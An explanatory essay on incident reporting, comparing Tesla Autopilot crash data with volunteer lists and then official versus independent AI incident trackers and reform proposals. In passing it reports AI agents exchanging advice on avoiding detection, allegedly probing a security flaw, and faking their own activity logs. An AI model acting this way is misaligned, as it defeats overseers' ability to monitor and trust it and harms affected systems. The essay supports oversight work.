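The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report certain crashes since mid-2021. Its standing order covers both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which need a human driver to pay attention. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company cannot leave out a crash just because Autopilot switched itself off at the last moment.

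NHTSA publishes the reports, and in June 2023 *The Washington Post* used the data to count 736 crashes since 2019 involving Teslas in Autopilot mode, including at least 17 fatal ones. A year earlier, officials had definitively linked only three deaths to the technology.

Volunteers keep their own lists of Tesla crashes. TeslaDeaths.com records any fatal accident involving a Tesla, whatever the cause, and marks the deaths that someone has linked to Autopilot. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of Autopilot crashes, which included 51 reported deaths in October 2024. Investigations by the regulator or expert testimony had confirmed 44 of them.

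Wikipedia's 51 deaths and the *Post*'s 17 fatal crashes are not directly comparable, so the difference does not show that companies concealed two-thirds of the deaths. Wikipedia's list covers the whole world, goes back to 2016 and ends more than a year after the *Post*'s count. A fair comparison would have to match individual US crashes over the same period by date, place and victim.

| | Company reports | Volunteer lists |
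|---|---|---|
| Place and period | US, since mid-2021 | Worldwide, since 2016 |
| Sources | Data from the car, complaints and legal claims | News, lawsuits and official investigations |
| Harm covered | Deaths, injuries and some damage | Mainly deaths |
| Likely to miss | Crashes the company never learns about | Crashes that get no publicity |
| Likely to get wrong | Details the company did not check | Whether Autopilot was on |

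Companies can't report crashes they have no record of, even when the law requires it, and NHTSA itself found that this leaves a large gap in the official data. When it closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it concluded that Tesla did not know about every crash, even severe ones. Tesla mostly received data from crashes in which airbags or similar devices had deployed, and only if the car had a mobile connection. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police.

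The official series has breaks too. In June 2025 the regulator narrowed the order, so a towed car alone no longer makes a driver-assistance crash reportable. A fall in reports after that date could come entirely from the new rule.

Volunteers have different problems. Bystanders can see that a Tesla has crashed but usually can't tell whether Autopilot was on, and a driver who faces prosecution has a reason to blame the software. The company's data can often settle that question. But Tesla has asked the regulator to withhold the company's written descriptions of crashes as confidential business information. Court documents from a lawsuit may supply the missing account, so people can use both records to understand a crash when either one would be insufficient.

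### When a second record helps

An independent record adds most when it draws on different sources from the official one. Von Arx and Slade Byrd searched public websites, which hold traces of agents whether or not a company has checked its logs, so their evidence did not depend on OpenAI's willingness to disclose incidents. A tracker built from OpenAI's disclosure page could not reveal any incident beyond the nineteen listed there. Journalists' lists of police killings exposed so much that was missing from official statistics because they, too, drew on different sources.

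Publishing the data lets officials and other volunteers act on it. After the wiki report described what the agents' messages looked like, people could search for similar ones elsewhere. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office was aware of the RubyGems incident and in contact with OpenAI, even though the company had filed no report. An independent finding can thus start an inquiry by officials, who, unlike volunteers, have the power to demand documents.

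Trackers also include events that fall below legal thresholds. AIID lists the case of the AI scribe that invented a patient's drug use, although it would not be a critical safety incident in California because it killed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. If a hundred hospitals had the same problem, entries like this one might be the first sign of a pattern, even though no single case would require a report.

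Volunteers also publish sooner, but their early records can be incomplete or wrong. The COVID volunteers published every day, while death certificates took months to process but proved more complete. AIM had its first entries on the wiki within a day but got the year wrong. Fast records are best for learning that something has happened, while slower ones are best for establishing exactly what happened. News reports can also contain errors. Fortune (2026), for instance, placed the Hugging Face hack in August, although Hugging Face had announced it in mid-July.

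A common format would make the two kinds of record easier to combine. The European Commission has said that it seeks to align its approach to Article 73 with AIM and the OECD's common reporting framework. If officials and volunteers recorded the same basic fields, such as the date, system, harm and evidence, a researcher could match their lists and look for events missing from one of them. The benefit would be small if the official list stayed confidential.

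### When a second record misleads

Uneven searches can distort comparisons between companies, as Atherton's searches in Kosovo can between countries. After the wiki story, volunteers looked for traces of OpenAI's agents in particular, so a list of rogue-agent websites from that month can't show which company's agents misbehave most. To support such a comparison, the volunteers would need to state which sites they searched, for which signs and for how long, and to include the searches that found nothing.

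Voluntary disclosure creates a similar distortion. Suppose two companies each have 50 incidents. One reviews all its logs and publishes 19, and the other checks a few and publishes two. A ranking by incident count would make the more open company look almost ten times as dangerous. Companies will notice this, and some may decide to search less carefully for incidents.

The RubyGems case shows how a disputed allegation can come to be treated as fact. The researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt at exploitation. A database can record this dispute accurately by attributing each claim, as AIID does, but the attribution is lost when someone downloads the entries and counts them all as attacks.

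Treating an empty record as evidence of safety is a dangerous mistake. In July, KQED pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed containment failures, and warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had avoided them. By September, Meta had disclosed incidents as well.

A tracker's list can be empty even when several dozen incidents have occurred. If a tracker has a 5% chance of recording each event, independently of the others, it has about a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁸) of recording none of 58 events. Empty official lists can also mislead. If California's first annual summary contains no critical safety incidents, this won't mean that 2026 was a quiet year, since the state has already said that the Hugging Face hack did not qualify.

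Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell a company that has had no reportable incidents from one that has failed to report them. An independent record can't fully resolve this, but one well-documented incident that meets the threshold and is missing from the official list would prove a failure to report.

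### Proposals for better reporting

Two groups published proposals that autumn. GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, wants to change what companies must report and what happens next. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses as well as incidents.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
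3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would close the gap that left the Hugging Face hack outside California's law, but they would also produce many more reports. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the current threshold, saying SB 53 does not aim to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Too many trivial reports could hide the important ones, as AIM's many hazards do. But OpenAI's 19 disclosed incidents in about nine months would not overwhelm a state agency. The federal definition of a near miss, which requires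 a foreseeable or imminent risk of an actual incident, would also exclude most ordinary software errors.

Independent investigations would help only if the investigators could choose their own questions. METR and Redwood could not examine OpenAI's actions in May because the company set the dates. A legal right of access would remove that limit, but it would not supply enough qualified investigators. METR's assessment at Anthropic alone took 11 weeks.

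Better attribution would have helped the wiki's moderator most. If the agents' edits had carried a reliable label showing which company ran them, the moderator could have contacted OpenAI in June. But agents on the wiki exchanged advice on avoiding detection, and such agents might remove a label if they could, so the label would have to be part of the network connection or the account, beyond the agent's control.

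The hardest conflict is over legal protection for incident reports. Hoefer notes that a candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use. Without protection, companies have a reason to write vague reports or avoid looking for incidents, but broad protection could stop injured people from proving their case. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. A narrower protection might cover the report but leave the underlying logs available to courts.

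The Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, thinks the laws aim at the wrong systems. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo on New York's law, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that training compute is a poor measure of the risk from agents. They would look instead at how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. By those measures, a small model with access to a bank account could matter more than a large one that only answers questions.

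Such criteria fit the risk better but are harder to apply. Developers know how much compute they used, but lawyers could easily disagree about how autonomous an agent is. The rules might also reach far more people, since developers had already released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and many of those developers have no legal department. Matias and Zhang partly address this by calling for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, along with common standards for reports and incident analysis.

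They also raise a problem for GovAI's recommendation on preserving data. They argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific method for minimising this. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which supports the concern. Preserved logs are therefore most useful when the agent cannot write to them and investigators can compare them with a second source, such as the victim's records.

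Members of the public could supply some of those second sources. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) builds on an earlier proposal to combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with a standard set of information for all three. California's portal lets anyone report, as would New York's planned one, but only critical safety incidents qualify. A wiki moderator who found strange messages would have to know that AI agents wrote them, that a frontier model was involved and that the case met the legal threshold. A tracker such as AIID requires much less, and could pass cases on to the state when they appear to qualify.

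Open-weight models make outside reporting even more important. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself between devices. The developer of such a model has no logs of how people use downloaded copies, so it cannot report incidents it does not see. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build and run agents. If the person running the agent is the attacker, only the victims and outside investigators are likely to report anything.
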